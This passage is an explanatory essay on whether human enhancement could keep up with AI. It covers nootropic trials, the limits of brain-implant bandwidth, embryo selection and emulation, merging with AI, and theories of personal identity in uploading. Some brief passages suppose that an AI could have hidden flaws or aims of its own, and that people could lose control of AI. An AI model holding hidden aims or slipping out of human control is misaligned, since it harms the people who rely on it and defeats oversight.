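Most of these studies used simple laboratory tests, and chess is more demanding. Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues gave 39 male players modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo on different days (*Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess*, 2017). The men played 15-minute games against the engine Fritz 12, set to match each player's strength. Over all 3,059 games, the drugs did not affect the results. Players took longer over their moves on all three drugs and lost more games on time. When the researchers left out the 183 games lost on time, players scored better on modafinil and methylphenidate than on the placebo.

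ECNP's press release *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017) compares the drugs' benefit to always playing white, which it says gives a player about a 5% better chance of winning. If that means an expected score of 55% instead of 50%, the gain is 35 Elo points, or about 4% of the gap between Carlsen and a top engine. That estimate is generous, because the calculation leaves out the games in which the drugs probably did the most harm.

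It may not apply to Carlsen at all. Mihailov and Savulescu (2018), in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, point out that the players in the trial were amateurs. They suggest the drugs helped by stopping people from moving too quickly, which professionals have already learned not to do. In other research they review, stimulants tended to help people who did badly without them and sometimes made the best performers worse.

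*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in a harder task. Forty people chose items to pack in a knapsack, aiming for the highest total value within a weight limit. They took each of the three drugs and a placebo in separate sessions. On the drugs they worked harder, and on methylphenidate they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as on the hardest ones after a placebo. But they solved no more problems, and the knapsacks they packed were slightly less valuable. Their first attempts were more random, and each change they made improved the result less. People whose changes were better than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs.

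These were all short trials, so regular use could have better or worse effects. But nothing in them suggests that a drug could take a person beyond the normal human range.

### The bandwidth argument

Elon Musk co-founded the implant company Neuralink partly because he thinks people will need a much faster connection to computers to keep up with AI. He argues that a phone already extends its owner's memory and knowledge, but the owner has to operate it with two thumbs. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he estimated that a person puts out less than one bit per second, averaged over a day, while computers can exchange trillions. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) A brain-computer interface, which reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it or does both, would remove the need to type.

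The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister reply in *The unbearable slowness of being* (2025) that the thumbs aren't the bottleneck. A skilled typist produces 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for speech, competitive video games and memory contests. Memory contests require little of the hands, which suggests that the limit is in the brain. The senses take in about a billion bits per second, but people seem to use only about 10 of them to decide what to do. On this view, even a perfect implant would let Musk communicate no faster than he does by telephone.

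Their estimate covers deliberate behaviour. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who study how the brain controls movement, objected in 2025 that the brain also does a great deal of fast work that people aren't aware of, such as constantly correcting their movements. An implant might read some of this activity, but that wouldn't help anyone follow an AI system's argument. An implant could help with that only if people have useful thoughts much faster than they can express them, and nobody has shown that they do.

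In *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (2023), Carl Shulman, who has written about AI and genetic enhancement, also thinks the main limit is how fast people think, not how fast they communicate. He adds that a helpful AI would understand spoken requests very well, so it wouldn't need a direct connection to the brain.

Sending information into the brain raises a different problem. Screens already deliver information from the internet to the brain through a visual system that is good at absorbing it, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. To improve on reading, an implant would have to connect new knowledge to what the person already knows and believes, and scientists don't know how the brain stores any of this.

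### What implants have done for patients

The table converts the speeds of several ways of communicating into bits per second, using Zheng and Meister's figure of one bit per character and five characters per word:

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant, attempted finger movements (BrainGate) | 22 | 1.8 |
| Implant, imagined finger movements (Neuralink) | 40 | 3.3 |
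| Implant, attempted speech (2023) | 78 | 6.5 |
| Skilled typing | 120 | 10 |
| Ordinary conversation | about 150 | 12.5 |

Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports the first result, from BrainGate, a network of academic trials. The participant got only 1.6% of words wrong, with help from a language model that corrected the output. The second figure is Neuralink's own maximum, as reported in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). The third comes from a study by Metzger and colleagues, whose patient could use a vocabulary of 1,024 words. About a quarter of the words came out wrong, so the true rate was lower than 6.5 bits per second.

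Speech implants have since become much more reliable. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. He used his implant every day for two years without researchers present, and was able to work full time.

Moving a cursor is the one task where implant users may have overtaken able-bodied people. In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second and said this was better than most able-bodied people could do. It had earlier given a figure of 8 to 10 bits per second for able-bodied people using a mouse. Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, cautions that the company published the result itself and that records from different laboratories are hard to compare because the tasks differ.

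The record also can't be compared with the figures in the table. In a cursor test, a person might click on one highlighted square in a grid of 1,024. If every square is equally likely, each correct click counts as ten bits, so 11.32 bits per second would take about 68 correct clicks a minute. If we scored typing the same way, treating the 26 letters and the space as equally likely, the BrainGate participant's 22 words per minute would count as 8.7 bits per second instead of 1.8. The cursor record therefore doesn't show that anyone has exceeded Zheng and Meister's limit.

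### Why restoring a function is easier than exceeding it

When a paralysed person tries to move a hand, the part of the brain that controls movement still produces the command, but injury or disease stops it from reaching the muscles. An implant picks up the command in the brain, and software translates it. A healthy person's hands and voice already carry out such commands well, so an implant that reads those commands adds little.

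Raising someone's intelligence would be a different kind of task, because a device can't read an answer the brain hasn't produced. If a person can't see why a chess move wins, a perfect recording of their brain won't contain the reason. The device would have to improve the person's thinking or do some of it, and none of the trials above tested that.

Adding electrodes to a brain implant brings diminishing returns. Infobae's *Implantes cerebrales en personas con parálisis siguieron captando señales* (2026) reports on 20 BrainGate implants in 14 people, some of which still worked after more than seven years. The quality of the decoded movements rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, so going from 100 electrodes to 200 would improve it about as much as going from 200 to 400. Ten improvements of that size would take about a thousand times as many electrodes.

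That pattern comes from small implants and simple cursor tasks, so it may not hold for newer devices. One company, Paradromics, claims much higher rates for its device. *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2026) reports over 200 bits per second, compared with about 10 for electrodes on the brain's surface and about 1 for electrodes inside a blood vessel. But the test, done before any use in patients, measured how much information the device could pick up, not how fast a person could decide what to say.

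### The trials at the end of 2026

Neuralink is furthest along. Its implant sits in the skull, and a surgical robot threads flexible electrodes into the brain. On 25 November the company announced that the American regulator, the FDA, had approved the country's first "pivotal" trial of an implanted interface, which is the kind that can lead to approval for sale. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that more than 30 people had taken part in the company's trials by then, up from 21 in January. The new trial will measure whether the implant makes patients more independent. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that the company hasn't said how many people will take part or when the trial will finish.

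Synchron avoids opening the skull by passing its implant through a vein in the neck to a blood vessel near the part of the brain that controls movement. Ten people received the first version. According to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026), the company has paused trials of the second version because of a problem with the cable that carries the signals. Synchron says the problem doesn't affect safety.

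Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, is more openly interested in healthy users. It launched in January 2026 with about $250 million and a plan to connect to neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. It was then a research programme with no results in patients.

A healthy person has less to gain from brain surgery than a paralysed one, and the risks are still unclear. An earlier safety report on 14 BrainGate participants, cited by Infobae, recorded six serious events linked to the device or the surgery, though none led to permanent major disability or to the implant's removal. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, warns that studies are small and sometimes include the same patients, and that long-term monitoring is incomplete. A successful pivotal trial would provide evidence for treating paralysis,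 but a company that wanted to sell implants to healthy people would need to start again with different trials.

### Choosing the best of ten embryos

Fertility clinics can create several embryos, test their DNA and transfer the one with the best predicted score for some trait. For IQ, the expected gain over an average embryo from the same parents is:

gain = 1.54 × 15 × √(R² / 2)

The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. One standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. R² is the share of the population's variation in IQ that the genetic score explains. We halve R² because embryos from the same parents have about half as much genetic variation as unrelated people.

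In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated what a perfect predictor could achieve. They assumed, in effect, an R² of 0.5, with the other half of the variation coming from the environment, chance and genetic effects that don't simply add up. The formula then gives 1.54 × 15 × 0.5, or about 11.5 IQ points, which would move an average child to roughly the 78th percentile.

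Predictors are far from perfect. Lee and colleagues (2018) used data from 1.1 million people to produce a score that explained 7 to 10% of the variation in cognitive test results, which implies a gain of 4.3 to 5.2 points. Such scores also predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, because they partly reflect the effect of growing up in a particular kind of family. If this weakens the prediction by a quarter, the gain falls to between 3.2 and 3.9 points. Karavani and colleagues (2019) calculated that the technology of the time would give a gain of about 2.5 points.

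The Guardian reported in 2024 that an American company, Heliospect, was advertising a larger gain, of more than six IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. By the formula, a gain that large would require a genetic score that explains about 14% of the variation in IQ and predicts IQ as well among siblings as among unrelated people.

All these figures are projections. Nobody has selected a group of embryos for predicted IQ and tested the adults they became. The formula also assumes that a couple has ten usable embryos, though many couples get fewer, and that the best one leads to a birth. The figures are also averages, so a particular child could easily turn out less able than a rejected embryo would have been.

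The gain would arrive slowly in any case. A child from an embryo chosen at the end of 2026 would be born in 2027 and turn 20 in 2047. Shulman and Bostrom also considered accumulating gains faster by growing eggs and sperm from the cells of selected embryos, combining them and selecting again. They estimated that five rounds might add as many as 65 points. Scientists have made eggs from stem cells in mice but have not produced a child this way. Any children would still need two decades to grow up.

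### Editing genes and copying brains

Gene editing changes DNA directly, and doctors can already use it to treat some diseases. In 2023 regulators approved Casgevy, which treats sickle cell disease by editing a patient's blood cells outside the body. But sickle cell disease comes from a fault in one gene, while thousands of variants influence intelligence, each by a tiny amount. If each successful edit added 0.2 IQ points, it would take 58 edits to match the 11.5 points from Shulman and Bostrom's perfect predictor. Scientists would also need to know which variants to edit, because many of those linked to intelligence don't affect it themselves and only sit near ones that do.

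Editing adults' genes would avoid the twenty-year wait, but the tool would have to reach billions of brain cells safely. The edits might still come too late in life, because many of the genes behind differences in intelligence act while the brain is first developing, as Shulman points out. No trial has raised a healthy person's intelligence by gene editing, so any figure for the gain is a guess.

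Whole brain emulation would be the most powerful option if it worked. Scientists would scan a brain in enough detail to reproduce its activity on a computer. The emulation could run faster as computers improved, and people could copy it. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out information an emulation would need, such as how strongly each neuron responds to its neighbours and how this changes with learning.

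Shulman expects that advanced AI could develop brain emulation quickly, and thinks emulation would be much more powerful than an implant. But it would then arrive after the AI that people wanted to keep up with. He also sees a risk in trying to develop emulation first, because researchers who understood parts of the brain well enough to copy them might use that knowledge to build a new kind of AI before they could emulate anyone.

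### Which comes first?

*We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 LessWrong post, guesses that upgrading human minds would take about 15 years, while people might lose control of AI in about six. Two readers thought 15 years was too optimistic. One gave 30 years as the fastest plausible case, and the other, who had left a neuroscience PhD to work on AI, said 50 to 75. These are all guesses, but in each case the upgrade would come after the possible loss of control.

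By comparison, the leading Metaculus bots nearly caught up with professional forecasters in about nine months. A child from an embryo chosen at the start of that period would barely have been born by the end. This measure covers only forecasting, and the questions changed between rounds. AI progress could also slow down, but it would have to slow enormously, or stop, for the genetic methods to catch up.

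Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that augmented people couldn't keep pace with AI. They compare augmentation to building cyborg horses in 1908 to compete with the Model T. In principle, someone could build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car, but not before building the racing car. The analogy can't settle the matter, but augmentation does have a disadvantage. AI developers can redesign their systems every few months, while anyone augmenting a person has to work around a brain that nobody designed, and few people would volunteer for the experiments.

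They still support human augmentation, because smarter people might find a way out of the danger. Shulman agrees that the benefit would come mainly from better decisions early on, such as how to make the first very capable systems safe. He thinks augmented people could stay competitive for a few weeks or months at most. He also suggests that if an implant could show whether someone was telling the truth, American and Chinese leaders could use it to check each other's promises about AI.

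A small rise in average IQ could greatly increase the number of people with very high IQs. About 1.3 people in 1,000 have an IQ above 145. If embryo selection raised a whole generation's average by four points, about 3 in 1,000 would, more than doubling the number of people at that level who could work on the hardest problems. For this to help with AI, though, governments or developers would have to hold AI back for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares want them to, and say augmentation is no substitute for halting AI research.

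### Would merging with the machine help?

Advocates of merging argue that if a person and an AI form one system, the system gets better whenever the AI does, so the person never falls behind. *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, by McConaghy, describes how this might happen. A silicon "co-brain" could offer at least 100 times the storage and computing power of a biological brain, but a slow connection to the brain would limit it at first. As the connection improved, the silicon part would do more of the work, until it did nearly all of it. McConaghy maintains that the result would still be the same person, in the way that a bicycle feels like part of its rider.

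The first half of this is right, because a better AI does make the combined system better. But that doesn't mean the combination keeps up with an AI working alone. Suppose a piece of work takes an hour. The AI spends 54 minutes on it, and the person spends five minutes thinking and one minute communicating. Now suppose the AI becomes 100 times faster, and could also do the person's share:

| Who does the work | Time |
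|---|---|
| Person and original AI | 60 minutes |
| Person and faster AI | 6.5 minutes |
| Person and faster AI, with instant communication | 5.5 minutes |
| Faster AI alone | 0.6 minutes |

The merged system is now about nine times faster, but even with a perfect connection it still takes roughly nine times as long as the AI alone. Closing the rest of the gap requires the person to do less of the thinking. Shulman likewise says that human-AI cyborgs would become "basically AI systems".

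Keeping the person would be worth the delay if those five minutes added something the AI couldn't supply. Centaur chess worked this way while engines still had weaknesses that people could spot. A person could also contribute goals instead of ability, which wouldn't need a fast connection. Even at 10 bits per second, a person can convey 600 bits in a minute, enough for a short set of instructions. But someone who gives instructions and leaves the work to the AI is in the same position as any other user, and still has to find out whether it did what they wanted.

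According to Tesla Mag, a Neuralink patient who can no longer speak can already direct an AI agent, xAI's Grok, by thinking "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task. Grok then carries it out on his computer by itself. If Grok improves, he will get more done, but so will anyone who types the same request. The implant restores his ability to make requests, which matters a great deal to him, but it doesn't make the agent more capable.

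McConaghy's best argument is about goals. He doubts that anyone could control a system 1,000 times smarter than a person, so he proposes starting with a person and increasing the intelligence from there. If the person's values guided each step, the final system might keep them. But a fast connection doesn't guarantee this. A company would train the silicon part, as one trained Grok, and that part could have hidden flaws or aims of its own. Shulman therefore thinks people shouldn't let an AI they don't trust read from and write to their brains. Someone would have to make the AI trustworthy before the merger, which is the problem that merging was supposed to avoid.

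## Would an augmented person still be the same person?

McConaghy's plan is to start with a person and increase their intelligence, which benefits that person only if they still exist at the end. He thinks they would. Philosophers disagree, partly because "the same person" can mean two things.

Numerical identity means being one and the same individual at two times. A flower that grows, changes colour and wilts is still numerically the same flower. Narrative identity is a person's own understanding of who they are, held together by the story of their life. A teenager who asks "Who am I?" knows which individual they are, but not what they care about most or how they want to live.

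In 2003 the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the American government, warned that people who improve themselves with biotechnology risk "turning into someone else". DeGrazia (2005), in *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, thinks that such warnings often confuse the two kinds of identity. He reconstructs the reasoning like this:

1. This technology alters a person's identity.
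2. Altering a person's identity is highly problematic.
3. This technology is therefore highly problematic.

If a drug changes someone's personality, the first statement is true of their narrative identity. But the second is obvious only for numerical identity, because ending that would mean destroying one person and putting another in their place. The argument fails if "identity" changes meaning between the two statements.

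DeGrazia thinks an adult made much more intelligent by a drug or gene edit would still be numerically the same person. They would remember life before the change and keep most of their intentions and attitudes. Their narrative identity would probably change, as it does when someone gets fit or masters a skill, but he sees nothing wrong with that if the person freely chooses the change and identifies with it.

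*Identification with Change* replies that people may be unable to identify with such a change in advance. It draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experiences, which people can't properly imagine until they have had them and which may change what they want. Someone who has no idea what having a vastly more powerful mind would be like can hardly identify with having one. Changing some core traits might then be off limits in practice, even if nothing rules it out in principle.

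*Enhancement and Identity* points out that the two kinds of identity are also harder to separate in everyday thinking than in philosophy. A patient who fears becoming "a different person" may not know which kind they are afraid of losing.

### Four views of survival

Someone who takes a drug to improve their cognition keeps their memories and intentions, so it is fairly easy to say they are still the same person. Brain implants and digital copies are harder cases because theories of numerical identity conflict on whether the person would be the same.

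In the most popular theory, which goes back to John Locke, survival depends on psychological continuity. Derek Parfit's 1984 version is based on direct connections between a person and their earlier self, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention or keeping a belief. The connections are strong if there are at least half as many as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. A person survives as long as an unbroken chain of strong connections links the earlier self to the later one, and the chain doesn't split. A woman of 80 may remember nothing from when she was five, but the connections from each day to the next link her to that child.

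Theorists disagree about what must maintain psychological continuity for someone to remain the same person. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber (2025) distinguishes a wide view, on which any cause will do, from a narrow view, on which the same brain must keep supporting the person's mental life. Weber thinks the narrow view has the best claim to be the standard one.

Eric Olson argued in 1997 that people are living organisms and survive as long as the organism does. On this view, each of us was once a fetus without a mind and could end up in a permanent coma without one. Few people would value a life like that, but DeGrazia, who also considers us essentially human animals, treats what we care about as a separate question, according to a review of his later book *Human Identity and Bioethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

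Marya Schechtman's 1996 account emphasises the story a person tells about their own life, which connects their experiences and makes sense of how they came to be who they are. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) treat this as a theory of survival, in which surviving requires both psychological connections and a story that ties them together. DeGrazia uses Schechtman's work only to explain narrative identity.

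Parfit also argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, whether or not it amounts to identity. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) illustrates this with mind uploading. Suppose uploading your mind to one computer preserves you. If a technician also uploads it to a second computer, the two uploads can't both be you, since they are different individuals, and neither has the better claim. On Parfit's theory, you have therefore ceased to exist. Parfit asked, "how can a double success be a failure?", since the first upload is exactly as it would have been without the second.

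The table applies these views to three cases. It assumes that the technology works, though none of it does yet. In the last case, the scan destroys the original brain.

| View | Drug or edit that greatly raises intelligence | Gradual replacement of brain tissue by devices | Scan that produces a digital copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity, any cause | Survives if enough memories, aims and traits remain | Survives | Survives if there is only one copy |
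| Psychological continuity, same brain | Survives on the same condition | Survives if the replacement is slow enough | Dies |
| Living organism | Survives | Survives while the body stays alive | Dies |
| Self-told life | Survives if the change fits into the person's story | Survives on the same condition | Unclear, since two copies could continue the same story |
| Identity is not what matters | Much of what matters continues, but less as more of the person's outlook changes | Nearly all of what matters continues | Nearly all of what matters continues, even with several copies |

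The psychological verdicts also depend on the assumption that devices and copies can be conscious. If they can't, the last two columns could describe a machine that behaves like the person but has no experiences.

Philosophers disagree about which row is right. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 17% a biological one and 12% the view that identity is a further fact beyond mind and body, such as having the same soul. The survey asked about a machine that destroys a traveller and builds a perfect duplicate from new matter, though not about uploading. Of all respondents, 38% thought the traveller would survive and 31% thought they would die. Among those who favoured a psychological view, 67% chose survival, compared with 12% of those who favoured a biological one.

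Walker (2011) argues in *Personal Identity and Uploading* that uploading raises no harder problem of identity than the older thought experiments about moving a person into another body. If so, philosophers will still disagree about uploading after engineers learn how to do it.

### Two Daves

Chalmers imagines that someone uploads Dave's mind to a computer without harming his brain. This creates a second conscious being, DigiDave, alongside the original, BioDave. BioDave would presumably keep Dave's friends and possessions, because he is Dave. DigiDave would seem to be a new person with Dave's memories.

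DigiDave would be no different if the same procedure had destroyed Dave's brain. If he isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how BioDave's death could turn him into Dave.

Some philosophers answer that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. On this view, DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave no longer exists. But this makes DigiDave's identity depend on what has happened to somebody else.

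Chalmers thinks an optimist about uploading should instead treat the case as a split. On this view, Dave isn't strictly identical to either successor, but he survives as both, in Parfit's sense of having what matters. This avoids making one Dave's survival depend on the other's death, though it doesn't settle which of them would own Dave's property.

### One per cent a month

Replacing the brain gradually seems safer, because it never produces two Daves. Chalmers supposes that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain every month with circuits that do exactly the same job. After one month, the patient is surely still Dave. If he remains the same person from each month to the next, then he is still Dave after 100 months, when his brain is entirely artificial.

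Anyone who disagrees has to say that one particular operation killed him, or that he gradually died while behaving normally. If each operation replaced less of his brain, the fatal one could be the replacement of a single neuron. People lose neurons and replace the matter in their brains all the time, so the same reasoning might imply that ordinary life kills us too.

Chalmers gives a similar argument about consciousness. If the circuits couldn't support it, Dave's experience would have to either vanish when one tiny part was replaced or fade while he kept insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both implausible. Turner and Schneider propose testing this instead, by putting chips into areas of patients' brains responsible for consciousness and checking whether the patients report losing any of it. A report of loss would be strong evidence that a chip had failed. But if a chip perfectly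 copied the tissue's effects on the rest of the brain, the patient would report normal experience whether or not any had been lost.

Chalmers then argues that if Dave survives a replacement that takes 100 months, he should also survive one that takes hours, and sees no clear reason why minutes or seconds would be different. At the limit, the whole brain is replaced at once, which seems little different from destroying it and making a copy. Chalmers now has one argument that Dave survives destructive uploading and another that he doesn't. He leans towards survival but would hesitate to upload destructively, though he would be happy to upload gradually.

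Weir thinks Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement fails even when the replacement is slow. A person could probably survive having 1% of their brain replaced by a Lego brick, much as people survive minor head injuries, but nobody would survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Unlike Lego, circuits do the work of the tissue they replace, but Chalmers still needs to prove that this preserves the person and not just the behaviour.

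Weir also repeats two objections by Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider. First, the friends and relatives who Chalmers expects would accept the gradually uploaded Dave as the same man would also accept a perfect replica. Second, even if there is conscious experience at every moment during the upload, it might belong to Dave at the start and to somebody else by the end.

Weber gives a reason to think gradual replacement is different from sudden replacement. An object that persists is normally the main cause of its own later states. A table is red today largely because it was red yesterday. A new part needs time to become established in the object and help sustain it.

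In Weber's simplified model, an object has 100 parts, and a new part becomes established after three units of time. If someone replaces one part per unit of time, only three parts are too new to count at any moment. Faster replacement leaves a smaller share of established parts to carry the object forward:

| Parts replaced per unit of time | Established parts after ten units |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
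| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 70% |

If Dave's brain tissue is gradually replaced with silicon, he keeps the same brain while its material changes. Replacing it all at once destroys his brain and gives him a second one. On the narrow psychological view, survival requires the same brain, so Dave would survive only the gradual replacement.

This blocks the inference from gradual to instant replacement, but it doesn't give a surgeon a maximum safe speed. Nobody knows how long an artificial neuron would take to become an established part of a brain, or how low the share could safely fall. Weber accepts that some borderline cases may have no definite answer, which people find much harder to accept about themselves than about a table.

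Gradual replacement doesn't always prevent duplication either. Suppose the surgeons keep all the tissue they remove and reassemble it after 100 months. There are now two Daves again, one with the artificial brain and one with the original tissue. On Weber's account, the Dave with the artificial brain has the stronger claim to be the original, because that brain has been working continuously. On the same account, rebuilding a statue that crumbled long ago produces only a replica, even if the sculptor uses all the original stone.

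### Schneider's argument against merging

Schneider asks people to imagine adding a chip for memory, years later another for the internet, and then more and more enhancements. "At what point will you even be you?", Schneider, in *The Future of the Mind*, wants to know. She set out the argument behind this question in 2008, aiming it at transhumanists, who hope to use technology to go far beyond human limits. It has five steps:

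1. People who choose radical enhancement want to improve their own lives.
2. An enhancement can do this only if they survive it, so it must not remove anything essential to being them.
3. Transhumanists generally think the essential thing is a pattern, meaning the way a person's memories, senses and reasoning are organised, which could exist in a brain or a computer.
4. This theory is either false or too vague to show which enhancements people would survive.
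5. Transhumanists therefore can't justify radical enhancement as a benefit to the person who undergoes it.

*Future Minds* (Schneider, 2008) uses changes of different sizes to argue that the theory is vague. Erasing someone's childhood memories would remove too much of the pattern. Deleting a few memories to get rid of bad chess habits might be acceptable, but it is less clear whether someone could erase a whole relationship or add a new sense such as echolocation and still be the same person. Becoming superintelligent would probably take many of these intermediate changes.

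She also uses an example from the philosopher Thomas Reid. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he captures an enemy flag and remembers the flogging. As an old general, he remembers capturing the flag but not the flogging. If shared memories make someone the same person, the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, but the boy isn't the general, which is a contradiction. Parfit's chain avoids this because the general doesn't need to share any memories with the boy directly. Schneider accepts that some version of the theory could allow for gradual change, but doubts that it would also allow for a sudden boost to memory.

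She argues that the theory is false with a thought experiment in which a scanner records an astronaut's brain, destroys it and rebuilds it on another planet. If the scanner had failed to destroy the original, the person on the other planet would clearly have been someone else. Whether another creature lives or dies can't be essential to who someone is, so the duplicate isn't the astronaut in either case. Having the same pattern is therefore not enough to be the same person.

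She then considers someone who has 1% of their neurons replaced at each visit to the doctor. After the last visit, the brain consists entirely of new material, like the duplicate's. But no particular percentage could mark the point where the patient became a replica, so she concludes that something is deeply wrong with the pattern theory.

The duplicate is a serious problem for anyone who wants to upload, but a much weaker reason to refuse an implant. Even if having the same pattern isn't enough for survival, changing the pattern doesn't necessarily end a person. Adding a memory chip to an otherwise intact brain also doesn't create a duplicate. The missing percentage is a problem for other theories too. If a person is their brain, for example, it is still unclear how much of it a surgeon could replace before the person died.

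People could also enhance themselves for other reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares want smarter people who might find a way out of the danger from AI. A volunteer who would risk death to help find one could also accept the risk of becoming somebody else.

Turner and Schneider's later version is more cautious and more convincing. They imagine a product called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years, and argue that nobody knows whether it would kill the customer. They recommend "metaphysical humility", and want regulators to make sellers explain the dispute about identity to customers, just as drug companies have to disclose medical risks. They also advise people to prefer biological enhancements to those that replace parts of the brain.

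Even modest doubt about surviving should matter to a healthy customer. If Merge would discard their body, and they think there is a one in five chance that the organism view is correct, they should treat the procedure like an elective operation with a 20% death rate. This gives them little reason to refuse a pill, because on nearly any view of identity, the person survives taking one.

### Surviving, but losing interest

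Nicholas Agar makes a different objection, which applies even if the person survives. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he supports moderate enhancement but objects to radical enhancement, which he calls a transformative change. Such a change alters someone's abilities so much that it both causes and justifies a major shift in how they value their own experiences, beliefs and achievements.

After radical enhancement, someone who spent 20 years becoming a chess grandmaster might find chess as dull as noughts and crosses, their best games embarrassing, and their old friends hard to talk to. They could be very happy with new pursuits that no ordinary person understands. But when they have to decide whether to be enhanced, they still care about chess and those friends, and have good reason to want to keep caring about them.

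The enhanced person would probably be glad to have changed. Agar compares this to the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which people who have turned into aliens are content and recommend the change to everyone else, although their contentment is a poor reason to join them.

Agar also worries about people who are not enhanced. Radical enhancement might create "post-persons", whose higher moral status would give them a stronger claim than persons have to benefits and protection from harm. The unenhanced could then lose out even if everyone behaved morally.

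The objection about values depends on how much the enhanced person would lose. Greater ability doesn't always destroy an interest. Parents can enjoy noughts and crosses with a small child, though they mostly enjoy the child's company. People who refuse enhancement may also lose what they value. Lee Sedol lost his enjoyment of Go after a machine surpassed him, although he hadn't been enhanced. Agar's argument is strongest when people who refuse enhancement could go on living much as before.

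### Bostrom's replies and the comparison with growing up

Bostrom is much more enthusiastic. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), he argues that it could be very good for people to acquire abilities far beyond the human range. He considers three reasons to doubt this: people might lose their identity, their commitments to other people and projects, or a way of life that suits human beings.

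Shores (2009) quotes Bostrom's illustration of a doubt about becoming posthuman. It wouldn't be good for a clover to grow into a rhododendron, or for a fly to start living like a raven, so perhaps it wouldn't be good for a human to live as a posthuman. One possible answer is that humans, unlike clovers, already change greatly in the ordinary course of their lives, since every adult was once a baby. Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2007), an imaginary message from a posthuman to people today, presents self-transformation as a challenge "to grow up".

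Weir quotes Bostrom's reply that preserving identity "is not everything". Bostrom says people value things besides themselves, and might be satisfied if some parts of them survived and flourished. This resembles Parfit's view.

Weir objects that Bostrom can't rely on this while also appealing to self-interest, as he does when he signs the letter "Your Possible Future Self". Weir thinks transhumanists in general face a dilemma. They promise that readers will personally escape death and enjoy a better life. Weir argues that people care so much about this because they think of identity as a deep fact, like having the same soul. But to show that readers could survive uploading, transhumanists treat identity as a matter of continuity, and Parfit's argument implies that identity in this sense isn't worth caring about.

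The philosopher Ernest Sosa answers Parfit with an analogy. Someone who values cubes and learns that a cube is simply a solid with six square faces should start to value such solids, not lose interest in cubes. Likewise, people who learn that survival is psychological continuity should start to value continuity. Weir replies that they are more like someone who treasures amethyst for its supposed magical power to prevent drunkenness, then learns that it is just purple quartz. That person would have good reason to value it less.

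Which comparison is better depends on why people care about their own future. If they care because they believe in something like a soul, Weir is right. But many people who have never believed in souls still want very much to be alive next year, which suggests the concern doesn't depend on that belief.

Growing up is a stronger argument for Bostrom's side. A two-year-old can't read, plan a week ahead or understand most of what adults care about. Twenty years later, almost everything about that mind has changed, yet nobody thinks the child has died. In the interview *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, Schechtman describes a similar point from defenders of the organism view, that no new being seems to come into existence when a child learns to reason. On the psychological view, a chain of ordinary days connects the adult to the child. So a huge rise in ability can't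 be enough to end a person.

The comparison with growing up fits a drug or an edit better than a digital copy, since growing up doesn't involve scanning and destroying the brain. Agar could also reply that an adult who chooses radical enhancement may have a career, a marriage and promises to give up, while a toddler has none of these. The first radically enhanced person might also have nobody to grow up with, whereas children grow up alongside other children.

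The example of growing up does give us a reason not to dismiss what people think of a change after they have gone through it. Adults are glad they no longer live like toddlers, and most of us would take this as evidence that growing up was good for them. To treat the enhanced person's approval differently, Agar has to appeal to the attachments that person gave up.

### Speed, size and the chance to go back

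Parfit's theory has the odd result that whether a person survives an upgrade can depend on how fast it happens. Suppose an upgrade leaves someone with only 10% of their psychological connections to their earlier self. If this happens overnight, the chain of continuity breaks, because the theory requires at least half of the usual connections to hold from one day to the next. If the person instead keeps 90% of the remaining connections each day, the same loss takes 22 days and the chain never breaks. The person survives the slow upgrade but not the fast one, even if both produce exactly the same mind.

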